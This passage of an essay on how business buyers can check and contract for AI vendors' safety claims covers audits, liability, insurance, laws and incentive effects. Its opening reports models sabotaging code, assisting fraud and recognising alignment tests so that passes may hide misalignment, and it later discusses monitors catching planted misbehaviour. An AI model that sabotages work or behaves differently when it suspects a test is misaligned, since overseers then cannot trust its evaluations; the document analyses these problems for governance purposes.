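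*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers in high-stakes test scenarios. Evaluation awareness evidently doesn't hide every failure, although it may hide those of models that are better at recognising tests.

After shelving a model, a developer may keep adjusting its training until the next one passes. That model may pass because the developer fixed the fault or because the model recognises the test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its greater awareness of evaluation makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. It doesn't prove that explanation, because more capable models might notice tests more often however the developer trains them. Keeping some tests secret from the training team would help, and an auditor could confirm that the developer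 did so.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may eventually make more of alignment checkable. The finding that Mythos Preview suspected a test in 29% of transcripts is an early success because it measured something hidden. The same methods could show whether a model suspected a test when it passed an alignment test. Testers could then give more weight to passes without signs of suspicion. But they would need to know how often the method misses real suspicion, which requires cases where they know from another source whether the model suspected a test.

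A structured safety argument, which engineers call a safety case, can also help. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones, some of which are ordinary factual claims, and attaches evidence to each. For example, Anthropic's claim that its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe depends partly on how much of its models' internal work the monitors cover, which an auditor can measure. The coalition would still have to judge whether the eight listed dangers are the right ones. A safety case makes clear which parts an auditor has checked and which remain opinion, as long as nobody reports the checked parts as if they established the whole claim.

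### Statements an auditor could certify

Condition 8 has no agreed test, so it fails at the first of the five steps. Condition 7 does a little better, because a coalition can define a level of risk in a contract. But for rare and unprecedented events, no evidence available today would let an arbitrator decide whether the true risk was above or below that level. An auditor could certify narrower statements about the evidence vendors use to support such claims.

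| Statement | What the auditor needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran these 12 alignment tests on this version in June, with these results." | Test logs and the version's fingerprint | Whether the model recognised the tests |
| "In 30,000 trials of these tasks, the model took no prohibited action." | Transcripts and a written definition of a prohibited action | Failures rarer than about one in 10,000, and other tasks |
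| "This method found signs of test awareness in 12% of transcripts." | The transcripts and the method | Awareness that the method misses |
| "Our monitors caught 46 of 50 examples of misbehaviour that outside testers planted." | The testers' list and the monitors' records | Misbehaviour unlike the planted examples |
| "The model failed these ten tasks after testers had spent 200 hours trying to make it succeed." | Test records and access to the model | What better tools or more effort could achieve |
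| "An independent reviewer read our full risk report and published every disagreement." | The full report and the published review | Whether the reviewer is right |

The wording needs care, particularly in the first row, because a vendor that can repeat a test until the model passes can make almost any model pass. In the worked example, a misaligned model had a 60% chance of passing once. With three attempts, assuming they are independent, it has a 94% chance of passing at least once. If the vendor reports only the pass, the coalition's estimate of the chance of misalignment falls from 10% to 9.4%. The statement therefore has to include every attempt, and the vendor should register its list of tests with the auditor before running them.

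The statements also need dates, because a finding that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe may not hold for its successor.

A vendor that made all six statements honestly would give the fifty companies much better information than one that called its model safe. The companies' specialists could compare vendors, notice when results got worse, and decide how much risk to accept. The certificate should list the tests and results without calling the model "aligned" or "low-risk", because the auditor has not established that it is either.

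## Turning a failed check into a consequence

Suppose an auditor finds that a vendor reported a serious incident 40 days late. The bank can complain, but the vendor faces no consequence unless the contract specifies one.

### From a condition to a contract term

A shared condition binds a vendor only once members write it into their contracts. Six kinds of term do most of the work.

| Term | What it does | Example |
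|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The vendor promises that a stated fact is true | The certificate covers the teams that train and test this model |
| Audit right | An outsider may examine the vendor's records | A named auditor may read the incident log |
| Notice duty | The vendor must tell customers about an event by a deadline | Ten days' warning before a new version |
| Price reduction | The customer pays less after a breach | 10% off the annual fee for a late incident report |
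| Suspension | The customer may stop using the service, and paying for it, until the vendor fixes the fault | The vendor has switched off a safety filter |
| Termination | The customer may leave early without paying the remaining fees | The vendor has expelled the auditor |

Without an agreed remedy, the bank would have to claim damages, which courts usually award only for losses the customer can prove. An incident in another company's systems may have cost the bank nothing, even if the report was very late. With an agreed price reduction, the bank has to prove only that the report was late.

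The contract can also send disputes to binding arbitration, as the Bangladesh Accord did, but an arbitrator needs wording that can be applied to facts. This clause would work:

> The vendor will admit the auditor named in Annex A within 30 days of a written request and show it the records listed in Annex B. The fee falls by 2% for each further week of delay. After 90 days, the customer may end the contract without charge.

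This one would not:

> The vendor will maintain adequate alignment in every model it supplies.

To apply the first clause, the arbitrator needs the dates of the request and of the auditor's entry, which both sides will have in their emails. Without Annex B, a vendor could let the auditor into the building and show it nothing.

The second clause has no agreed test, so the arbitrator would have to invent a standard after the event. The vendor could fairly object that nobody had told it the standard beforehand.

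Torys' *Considerations in procuring vendor AI*, a law firm's guide for buyers, recommends strong warranties about results. If the parties agreed that certain data must lead to one decision and the tool makes another, the tool has malfunctioned, and the vendor shouldn't be able to blame the customer for relying on it. Such a warranty suits experience attributes, because the customer sees the wrong decision. For a credence attribute, someone has to discover the breach before any remedy can apply.

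### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

If vendors had to pay for every harm, buyers might not need to inspect them. The best-known experiment on credence goods seems to support this. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students trade as buyers and sellers for 16 rounds, in groups of four buyers and four sellers.

The game worked like the garage example. Each buyer had an even chance of a minor or a major problem, and a solution was worth 10 points. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Anyone who didn't trade earned 1.6 points.

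The researchers ran 16 versions of this market, switching four features on or off: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and buyers' ability to recognise a seller from earlier rounds. Liability ruled out undertreatment, and verifiability ruled out overcharging.

"Verifiability" has a narrower meaning here than in contract law. It means the buyer can see which service the seller delivered, but not whether it was the right one. An AI buyer with cryptographic proof of which model answered is in a similar position.

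These are the results without competition or recognisable sellers.

| Rules in force | Meetings that led to a trade | Share of the possible gains achieved | Major problems given the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, but sellers posted the equal-margin prices that the theory relies on only about 4% of the time. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which look fair because they split the gains equally if the seller is honest. But a seller who posts these prices earns 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

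Liability raised the average price buyers paid from 7.1 points with neither rule to 7.8 with liability alone, but buyers were still much better off overall.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a one-round version with people recruited online and found that liability made the market more efficient but verifiability did not. When copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles, no buyer traded without liability.

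*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the simulation with GPT-5.1. Liability again brought every buyer into the market. Without liability, most buyers joined over 16 rounds as prices fell, but sellers kept planning to undertreat them unless they were instructed to care about fairness or the total payoff. Verifiability brought little benefit.

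All these experiments make liability look easier to enforce than it is, because the software prevented sellers from undertreating anyone. Nobody had to detect undertreatment or prove that it had happened.

### How often an auditor has to look

Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel (2020), in *Monitoring institutions in health care markets*, removed that shortcut. Their 424 participants played patients and physicians. Prices were fixed, and physicians could cheat. An audit cost 1 point and revealed whether the physician had cheated. If so, the physician had to pay for the audit and compensate the patient.

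| Who ordered audits | Chance of an audit | Major problems given the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 40% |
| The computer, at random | 10% | 41% |
| The computer, at random | 35% | 16% |
| The computer, at random | 65% | 12% |
| The patient | The patient decided each time | 9% |

An audit chance of 10% had no effect because the expected penalty was smaller than the gain from undertreating a patient. A physician gained 4 points by undertreating and, if caught, paid 1 point for the audit and 10 in compensation. Undertreating was therefore profitable on average whenever the chance of an audit was below 4 in 11, or about 36%. To make it unprofitable at a 10% audit chance, the total penalty would have had to exceed 40 points.

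One version of the experiment is particularly relevant to AI because patients had to decide on an audit before learning whether the treatment had worked. They ordered audits 68% of the time, and undertreatment was again 9%. This suggests that a right to audit can protect buyers who can't see failures themselves, if they use it often and the auditor can find the truth. Undertreatment was still only 11% when the auditor caught just 80% of the cheating. These audits were cheap, but an audit of an AI company can cost $1 million or more.

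The same arithmetic applies to a contract. Suppose a vendor can save $2 million by skipping some safety tests, and the auditor would notice one time in four. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the penalty is more than $8 million. If the bank pays $2 million a year, a 10% price reduction costs the vendor $200,000. If all fifty companies pay that much and one audit finding triggers the reduction in every contract, the vendor loses $10 million.

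The coalition can't make up for rare audits by writing a huge penalty into the contract. Courts in England and the United States refuse to enforce an agreed sum for breach that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects. More frequent audits, or audits better at finding breaches, would avoid this problem.

### Ordinary losses and catastrophes

Liability can replace much of the checking when a loss is visible and easy to trace, because a company that expects to pay for such losses has a reason to prevent them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that a judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount its customer service chatbot had invented. The customer could see the promise and the cost of breaking it, so nobody needed to inspect the chatbot's training.

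*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of later research, concludes that liability improves markets under a wider range of conditions than verifiability does, but warns that it may work better in theory than in practice. Some treatments fail by bad luck, and a patient may know that a treatment failed without being able to prove it. A repaired car may break down weeks later because of the mechanic or the driver. If a patient at the hospital group receives a wrong dose, the vendor may likewise blame the nurse who ignored a warning.

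AI vendors also accept little liability by default. According to Torys, they commonly disclaim responsibility for customers' reliance on a model's answers and rarely offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses.

Liability gives much weaker incentives to prevent a catastrophe. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses parties who can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Because they can't lose more than they own, they take too little care.

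The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it benefits if people worry about such losses, but the figure is useful for an example.

Suppose a vendor has assets of $10 billion, and a precaution costing $100 million would lower the chance of that catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But the vendor can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected liability falls by only $50 million. A vendor that cared only about profit would not take the precaution.

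In the worst cases, there may be no working court, or no victim may survive to sue. Even in much less severe cases, most victims may have no contract with the vendor, so the coalition's remedies would not compensate them.

Legal scholars and economists have proposed several remedies:

- *Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets.* This puts more money behind the promise to pay. But insurance improves safety only if the insurer can observe the vendor's precautions and adjust the premium, and this brings back the problem of verification.
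- *Punitive damages for near misses.* Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should make the developer pay for the larger risk it took. A vendor can afford that payment because the catastrophe didn't happen. But the court has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and some catastrophes may come without a near miss.
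- *A shared industry fund.* American nuclear operators must contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, which together with their own insurance provides roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would cover less than a fifth of AIUC's estimate.

All three would help with large but survivable accidents. None of them removes the need to check a vendor's precautions before a catastrophe.

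### Insurance as a check backed by money

An insurer that must pay for failures has a reason to inspect the vendor, and may do so more carefully than a certifier that only collects a fee. AIUC based its AIUC-1 certificate on this idea. Stan (2026), in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, reports that Lovable was the first platform for AI coding agents to earn it.

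The standard has 51 requirements, covering areas such as protecting passwords and other secrets, running code in isolation, and human oversight. For each requirement, the company needs a written policy, a technical safeguard and a working process. Outside testers run attacks every quarter, and independent assessors check compliance. Customers of a certified agent also get insurance, through the Lloyd's of London market, against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

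A customer therefore doesn't have to settle who was legally at fault before somebody pays. Stan thinks insurers that price the risk provide more concrete accountability than a voluntary code does, because they have to be willing to lose money if the controls fail.

If the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a failure costs $10 million or $10 billion. The fifty companies should therefore ask for the payment limit and the list of exclusions along with the certificate. They should also check which company holds the certificate, because one for a coding agent provides little information about the developer of the underlying model.

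Other insurers are moving away from AI risks. According to the law firm Fenwick, ordinary policies used to cover some AI losses without mentioning AI. For example, a cyber policy could cover a data breach that involved an AI system. Insurers now want to define what they cover, sometimes by adding AI explicitly but more often by excluding it.

In January 2026, the analytics company Verisk released standard policy wording that excludes certain losses from generative AI. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that most insurers worldwide use Verisk's wording, and that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them.

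*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the research organisation CSIS, treats these exclusions as an obstacle to companies that want to use AI, and proposes four policies to build a stronger insurance market. If a buyer coalition requires only that the vendor hold liability insurance, a policy that excludes everything the coalition is worried about could meet the condition. The condition should therefore name the AI losses covered and the minimum payout.

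### Penalties that the law already provides

Some vendors already face penalties for breaking their safety promises.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days of discovery; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | $1 million per violation |
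| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; give the European Commission accurate information on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers that sign the code of practice accompanying the EU law agree to write a framework, follow it and give it to the Commission. The law itself doesn't require developers to publish one.

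The penalties vary widely in size. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under the EU law, a developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which may be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

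These laws make some previously unenforceable promises enforceable, but a vague framework is as hard for a prosecutor to enforce as for an arbitrator. California also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A vendor that never searched for incidents might use that defence, although a court could find its failure to search unreasonable.

Buyers can't enforce SB 53 themselves, because only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. They may not even hear about a problem, because developers send incident reports to a state office and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The coalition could fix both problems by contract, requiring vendors to send members a copy of each report, with security details removed, and making a breach of the statutory duty a breach of the contract.

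### Whether buyers can afford to leave

Termination is the strongest remedy in most contracts, but only if the vendor believes that customers would use it.

Buyers punish failures they can see, but being free to switch sellers protects them only if they can tell when a seller has failed them. In the 2011 experiment without liability, buyers traded in 57% of cases after a satisfactory treatment and in 32% after an inadequate one. When buyers could choose among four sellers, prices fell but undertreatment did not.

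AI buyers also have fewer alternatives than clothing brands, which can move orders among many factories, because only a handful of companies make frontier models. If most of those companies fail the same condition, coalition members can't stop buying from all that failed without giving up the best models. Fifty companies that jointly refuse to buy from one vendor may also break competition law, particularly if some of them sell AI themselves.

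Moving to another vendor is expensive too, because the bank would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and retrain its staff. If that costs $5 million, the vendor knows the bank won't leave over one late report. The vendor is more likely to believe the bank will claim a $200,000 price reduction. Termination is better kept for serious breaches, such as expelling the auditor.

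Members can make the threat more believable by keeping a second vendor's model tested and ready. They can also promise to give new projects only to vendors that comply, because withholding new business costs them much less than replacing a system already in use.

The vendor must first accept these terms, and Torys warns that customers may be able to negotiate only custom or high-value contracts. For off-the-shelf products, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests comparing the vendor's standard licence with the buyer's requirements to find the gaps. It also lists model clauses that a coalition could adapt to save drafting time, including the GovAI Coalition's template vendor agreement.

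The coalition's bargaining power depends on how much its business is worth to the vendor. The fifty companies spend $2 million each, or $100 million a year in total, which is 0.5% of revenue for a vendor with annual sales of $20 billion. If half of the $100 million is profit, the vendor would lose $50 million in profit a year by refusing the coalition's terms. It would probably admit an auditor if that cost $5 million, but it would not delay a major release by three months if the delay cost $1 billion.

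## Side effects of demanding only what can be checked

The easiest contract terms to enforce concern checkable facts, such as access lists, test dates and the scope of a certificate. A vendor that wins business by doing well on these may put less effort into safety work that nobody can check.

### How a reward for one task can take effort from another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what was on the test. Both could be right, because a reward affects how hard people work and how they divide their effort among tasks.

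In the simplest version of the model, one person does two tasks, and only one of them can be measured. How burdensome the person finds the work depends only on their total effort, and they will do some work without a bonus.

Suppose a vendor would employ 40 safety staff whatever its customers did, and doesn't mind which safety work they do. At the coalition's request, 10 of them write documentation and 30 search for hidden faults in its models. The first extra person would cost the vendor a net $10,000, the second $20,000, and so on.

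The coalition then starts paying $100,000 for each person's yearly output of documentation. The vendor hires ten more people and assigns all 50 to documentation, because searching for faults costs just as much and earns nothing. Buyers see five times as much documentation, but the vendor has stopped searching for hidden faults.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in this setting pays a fixed amount with no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to prove. A builder hurrying to earn the bonus might neglect details that the homeowner can't easily measure.

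The outcome is less extreme if the two tasks aren't perfect substitutes. Suppose each extra unit of a task raises the cost of the next unit of the same task by $1, and changes the cost of the next unit of the other task by c dollars. A reward of $3 per unit of documentation then changes documentation by 3/(1 − c²) units and research by −3c/(1 − c²) units.

| Effect of one task on the cost of the other | Change in documentation | Change in research |
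|---|---|---|
| Makes it more expensive (c = 0.5) | +4 | −2 |
| None (c = 0) | +3 | 0 |
| Makes it cheaper (c = −0.5) | +4 | +2 |

The best reward also depends on c. If an extra unit of documentation is worth $2 to buyers, an extra unit of research is worth $6, and buyers can measure documentation exactly, the best reward is 2 − 6c dollars per unit of documentation. When c is 0.5, this is −$1, so buyers should discourage documentation. When c is −0.5, it is $5, which is more than the $2 the documentation is worth.

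Some conditions on AI vendors probably belong in the last row of the table. For example, a system for searching transcripts for incidents also gives researchers examples of misbehaviour to study. A long policy document is more likely to belong in the first row, especially if the researchers have to write it.

A vendor may also have its own reasons to keep doing the unmeasured work. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant damages their own business, so a strong reward for sales is less dangerous. An AI vendor has a similar incentive to prevent accidents it would have to pay for, but a much weaker one to prevent catastrophes that would cost more than it owns.

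The fast-food contracts fit the model, but that doesn't prove the model explains them. LeBaron and Lister describe a closer parallel to safety certificates in *Ethical Audits and the Supply Chains of Global Corporations*. Companies in China's Pearl River region told them about investing in clean water and greener technology to win environmental certificates. This often harmed workers, because the companies cut labour costs by using more overtime and agency staff. But interviews can't establish how the companies would have treated workers without the certificates.

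The idea that documentation requirements would take people away from safety research is still conjecture in AI. An auditor could test it by comparing how a vendor's safety staff spent their time before and after the coalition introduced its conditions. One coalition might have little effect, since the fifty companies in the earlier example provide only 0.5% of the vendor's revenue.

Rewarding benchmark scores could similarly draw vendors' effort away from how a model behaves outside tests. A vendor can train its model on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a comparable case from 1989, in which a South Carolina teacher gave students the test answers to improve her own performance rating. How much training for the benchmark makes models worse elsewhere is also an open question.

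Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A vendor could have a separate team write the documentation, and an auditor could confirm that the researchers kept their staff and computing budget. But a budget is only a proxy, and a vendor could meet a staffing requirement by changing people's job titles.

### When certification makes a market worse

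A certificate can also do harm by changing how buyers see sellers that lack one. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, study a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, but trade still happens because enough sellers are good.

In an example that fits their model, 1,000 buyers each want one product, and half of the 500 sellers offer good ones. A bad product costs nothing to make and is worth nothing. A good one costs $25 to make, and buyers' valuations of it are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Without certificates, the 500 keenest buyers each have an even chance of getting a good product. The least keen of them values a good product at $50 and so would pay $25 for that chance. This sets the price at $25, which just covers a good seller's costs.

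Now suppose a free test becomes available. No bad seller can pass it, but 40% of good sellers fail by mistake. The 150 sellers who pass sell to the 150 buyers who value a good product most. That leaves 100 good and 250 bad sellers without certificates. Among the remaining buyers, the highest value placed on a good product is $85. With a 100-in-350 chance of getting one, that buyer will pay at most about $24. This doesn't cover the 100 good sellers' costs, so they leave the market.

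| Certification | Good products sold | Value to buyers minus all costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | $12,500 |
| Free and perfectly accurate | 250 | $15,625 |
| Free, but 40% of good sellers fail | 150 | $10,125 |
| Perfectly accurate, at $20 per seller | 250 | $10,625 |

With these numbers, a free test does more good than harm only if more than about 76% of good sellers pass. Sellers would still pay for the $20 test because a certified product sells for $75. But the total cost of testing exceeds the gain from matching good products to the buyers who want them most.

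The result depends on the market working reasonably well before certification. In Auriol and Schilizzi's example of the shirts, by contrast, buyers had already stopped paying for quality, so a certificate could do much less damage. Creane and colleagues also assume that nobody can influence the market price, that sellers can't retake the test and that quality is fixed, so certification can't encourage anyone to improve.

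AI doesn't fit these assumptions well, because a few large vendors set their own prices and can improve their safeguards. The model also leaves out paper compliance, because it assumes bad sellers never pass the test. The model is most relevant to a small, careful developer that can't afford a $1 million audit. If coalition members treat the lack of a certificate as a sign of danger, that developer may lose customers to a larger rival with worse safeguards. The coalition could avoid this by paying for the audit itself.

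### Demanding only what an arbitrator can confirm

Some buyers may conclude that a contract should still contain only verifiable conditions. They would argue that a condition no arbitrator can apply only adds paperwork, because the vendor faces no penalty for breaking it.

In the multitask model, a contract that rewards only checkable work may draw the vendor's effort away from work that buyers can't check. This seems to count against demanding only what can be checked, but adding a clause that promises "an aligned model" would not bring the effort back, because the vendor would still earn nothing for the uncheckable work. Buyers could instead reduce the reward for documentation, or reward checkable work that also helps research.

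The claim that promises matter only when breaking them costs money is harder to defend, because an engineer may win an internal argument by citing a public promise that no court could enforce. Supporters of demanding only checkable conditions can reply that the vendor can still make that promise publicly, as long as the coalition doesn't list it as a condition the vendor has met.

Demanding only what can be checked is a good rule for drafting contracts, but it excludes catastrophic risk and alignment, which may be the main reasons some members joined. A vendor that met every remaining condition could appear to have passed on safety as a whole. The coalition would need to state clearly which risks it had not assessed.

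### Asking for access before setting a safety level

A second position builds on Cotra's argument that the field needs much more published evidence before anyone can verify broad safety claims. If nobody knows which measurements track the risk, a threshold chosen today may reward vendors for improving a number that has little to do with it. An arbitrator can already enforce a right to see records, and the evidence auditors publish would help everyone choose better thresholds later.

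A vendor could open all its records and still sell a dangerous model. Supporters of demanding only what can be checked can answer that buyers who read the evidence are free to stop buying. But those buyers must be able to interpret the evidence, and even specialists disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

Giving an auditor access may also change what people write down. Engineers who expect an outsider to read their messages might discuss their doubts by phone. The auditor can partly avoid this by asking for logs and transcripts that the vendor needs for its own work.

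Delay is also a problem, because models may become dangerous before researchers agree on how to measure the danger. But the coalition can set narrow conditions before then, such as a limit on how many people can copy the weights. Putting access first therefore makes more sense for conditions 7 and 8 than for the other six.

### Starting with weak conditions and tightening them

The case for accepting weak conditions is that vendors will sign them now but would refuse strict ones. Auditors and buyers gain experience by using the weak conditions, and the coalition can raise the standard later.

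RE100 tightened its renewable electricity rules over time, which is some evidence that loose rules can be made stricter. But companies that benefit from a loose rule have a reason to defend it, as many did when the GHG Protocol proposed hourly matching.

Factory audits are a less encouraging precedent. In a 2012 report quoted by LeBaron and Lister, Nike concluded that monitoring often "only reinforces a pattern of hiding problems". The Rana Plaza building had passed a compliance audit months before it collapsed, and brands accepted the much stricter terms of the Bangladesh Accord only after the collapse.

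Supporters can respond by writing the later, stricter requirements into the first contract. For example, a vendor could agree to an AAL-1 audit in the first year and an AAL-2 audit in the second, with members free to leave if it refused. The vendor would then accept the stricter terms while it still wanted the coalition's business. If the contract only promised to "review the standard", the coalition would have to negotiate those terms later, when its members already depended on the vendor.

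### Refusing assurances that give buyers cover

The opposite view is that a weak assurance can be worse than none. Buyers want to look responsible, and a certificate lets them do so with little effort. Once they have one, they put less pressure on vendors and give governments a reason not to intervene.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power attributes the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. He argues that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver.

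LeBaron and Lister make a similar criticism of supply chain audits. Between 2012 and 2014 they conducted 25 interviews with auditors, executives, campaigners and suppliers in North America, Britain and China. They conclude that audits are "working" for corporations but failing workers and the environment.

They point to buyers' control over what auditors see and report. One auditor told them, "We will audit as far down as the brand wants to go". In 2012, the American clothing company REI audited factories that made up only 27% of its supply chain. Confidentiality clauses also let clients decide which findings to release. In 2008, investigators found 60 forced laborers at a British vegetable grower that had passed two audits months earlier.

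LeBaron and Lister also argue that companies used audits to deflect pressure for stricter regulation. Laws can strengthen this effect. LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing global supply chain sustainability through the ethical audit regime*, found that laws such as Britain's Modern Slavery Act made auditing seem a more legitimate way to govern supply chains.

The interviews are good evidence that people inside the industry know how weak many audits are, but much weaker evidence that governments would have regulated more strictly without the audits. Budget cuts and the difficulty of acting across borders also discouraged regulation.

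The criticism also doesn't apply to every audit. Power later argued, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), that auditing doesn't inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. The Gujarat trial and the Bangladesh Accord both produced real improvements. Defenders of the cover argument can reply that those auditors were independent and their findings had consequences, and that weak assurances lack both features.

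A coalition also loses something by refusing every weak assurance, because a specific statement that nobody can check now may later be shown to be false. It could collect such statements but forbid members to cite them as proof of safety. Members would then have the information without being able to use it to deflect blame, but the coalition would have to be willing to discipline any member that broke the rule.

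### Whether an unchecked assurance reduces a buyer's responsibility

The argument about cover raises the moral question of whether an assurance the bank can't check reduces its responsibility. Suppose the bank holds a letter from its vendor stating that catastrophic risk is low, while its $2 million a year helps to finance whatever risk there is.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are a global standard for companies but are not legally binding. They distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. If a bank's faulty AI assistant harms customers, the bank is at least directly linked to the harm.

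A break-in by a vendor's unreleased model is harder to classify. Under the United Nations' official guide to its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a company should assess the harm a supplier may do in connection with the company's own operations, products or services. It doesn't have to assess everything the supplier does. The bank's payments may help fund the laboratory the model escaped from, but the Principles don't clearly cover that connection.

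Where the Principles do apply, an unchecked letter gives the bank little protection. Under them, companies should look for possible harms, act on what they find and track whether their response works. According to the guide, contract terms mean less without reasonable evidence that the supplier is able and willing to meet them. Ignorance is unlikely to excuse a company that should reasonably have known. A low probability doesn't offset a very severe harm, which matters for catastrophic risk. Even careful due diligence doesn't automatically absolve a company that contributes to an abuse.

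Philosophers discuss similar cases as culpable ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he failed to read a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier failure a "benighting act", because it leaves someone unaware that what they do next is wrong.

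*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two views of when people are to blame for their ignorance. Volitionists think they are to blame only if they knew they should find out more. Attributionists think they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

Unlike John, the bank knows that it doesn't know whether the AI is safe. The letter is some evidence of safety if the vendor has a good record or faces penalties for lying, and the bank can reasonably rely on it to that extent. Otherwise, the bank is as aware of the possible danger as before. If the letter is false, the vendor deserves more blame, but that doesn't make the bank less blameworthy, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide between them.

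However, the bank provides only 0.01% of the revenue of a vendor with annual sales of $20 billion. The guide cites a common legal standard under which a party is complicit in a crime if it knowingly gives help that has a "substantial effect" on the crime. The bank would probably not meet that standard even if the vendor committed a crime.

Moral complicity may not require such a large effect. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a harm they intentionally take part in, even if their own contribution makes no difference. But a bank that only wants a customer service assistant doesn't intend to take part in a dangerous experiment. It is better to criticise the bank for being careless about where its money goes than to treat it as the vendor's partner.

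### Two buyers with the same letter

Suppose a small clinic has an identical letter and spends $20,000 a year on the same vendor's model. The bank could have paid $100,000 for its share of the coalition's audits but declined. The clinic had no coalition to join and could not afford $1 million for its own audit. A year later the vendor's model causes serious harm, and it turns out the vendor skipped several tests it had promised to run.

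An AAL-2 auditor would probably have noticed the missing tests, so by refusing the audit the bank helped keep itself ignorant of them. If its specialists had recommended the audit and its managers had rejected their advice to save money, volitionists and attributionists could both blame the bank. If nobody there had thought about the matter, volitionists might excuse the bank, while attributionists would ask whether it simply didn't care. The letter doesn't help the bank in either case, because the bank could have used the audit to check the letter's claims.

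The bank would have a better defence if the harm came from hidden misalignment that no auditor could have detected, because paying for the audit would not have revealed it. Critics could still object that the bank chose to finance a risk it knew nobody could measure, but they could say the same of a buyer that had paid for the audit.

The clinic has a good excuse for not auditing the vendor. Pongiglione (2021) points out in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* that nobody can know every consequence of their actions, so there must be a limit to what people can be blamed for not knowing. The United Nations guide also acknowledges that small companies have limited means, but it says they have the same basic responsibility as other companies and recommends outside experts and published sources. The clinic could have read METR's reviews for free and asked the vendor whether it admitted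 auditors. It would also have been wrong to tell patients that the model was safe when it had only the vendor's word.

The clinic has a weaker excuse if a coalition offers it membership, because at the bank's rate of 5% of AI spending, it would pay only $1,000 for its share of the audits.
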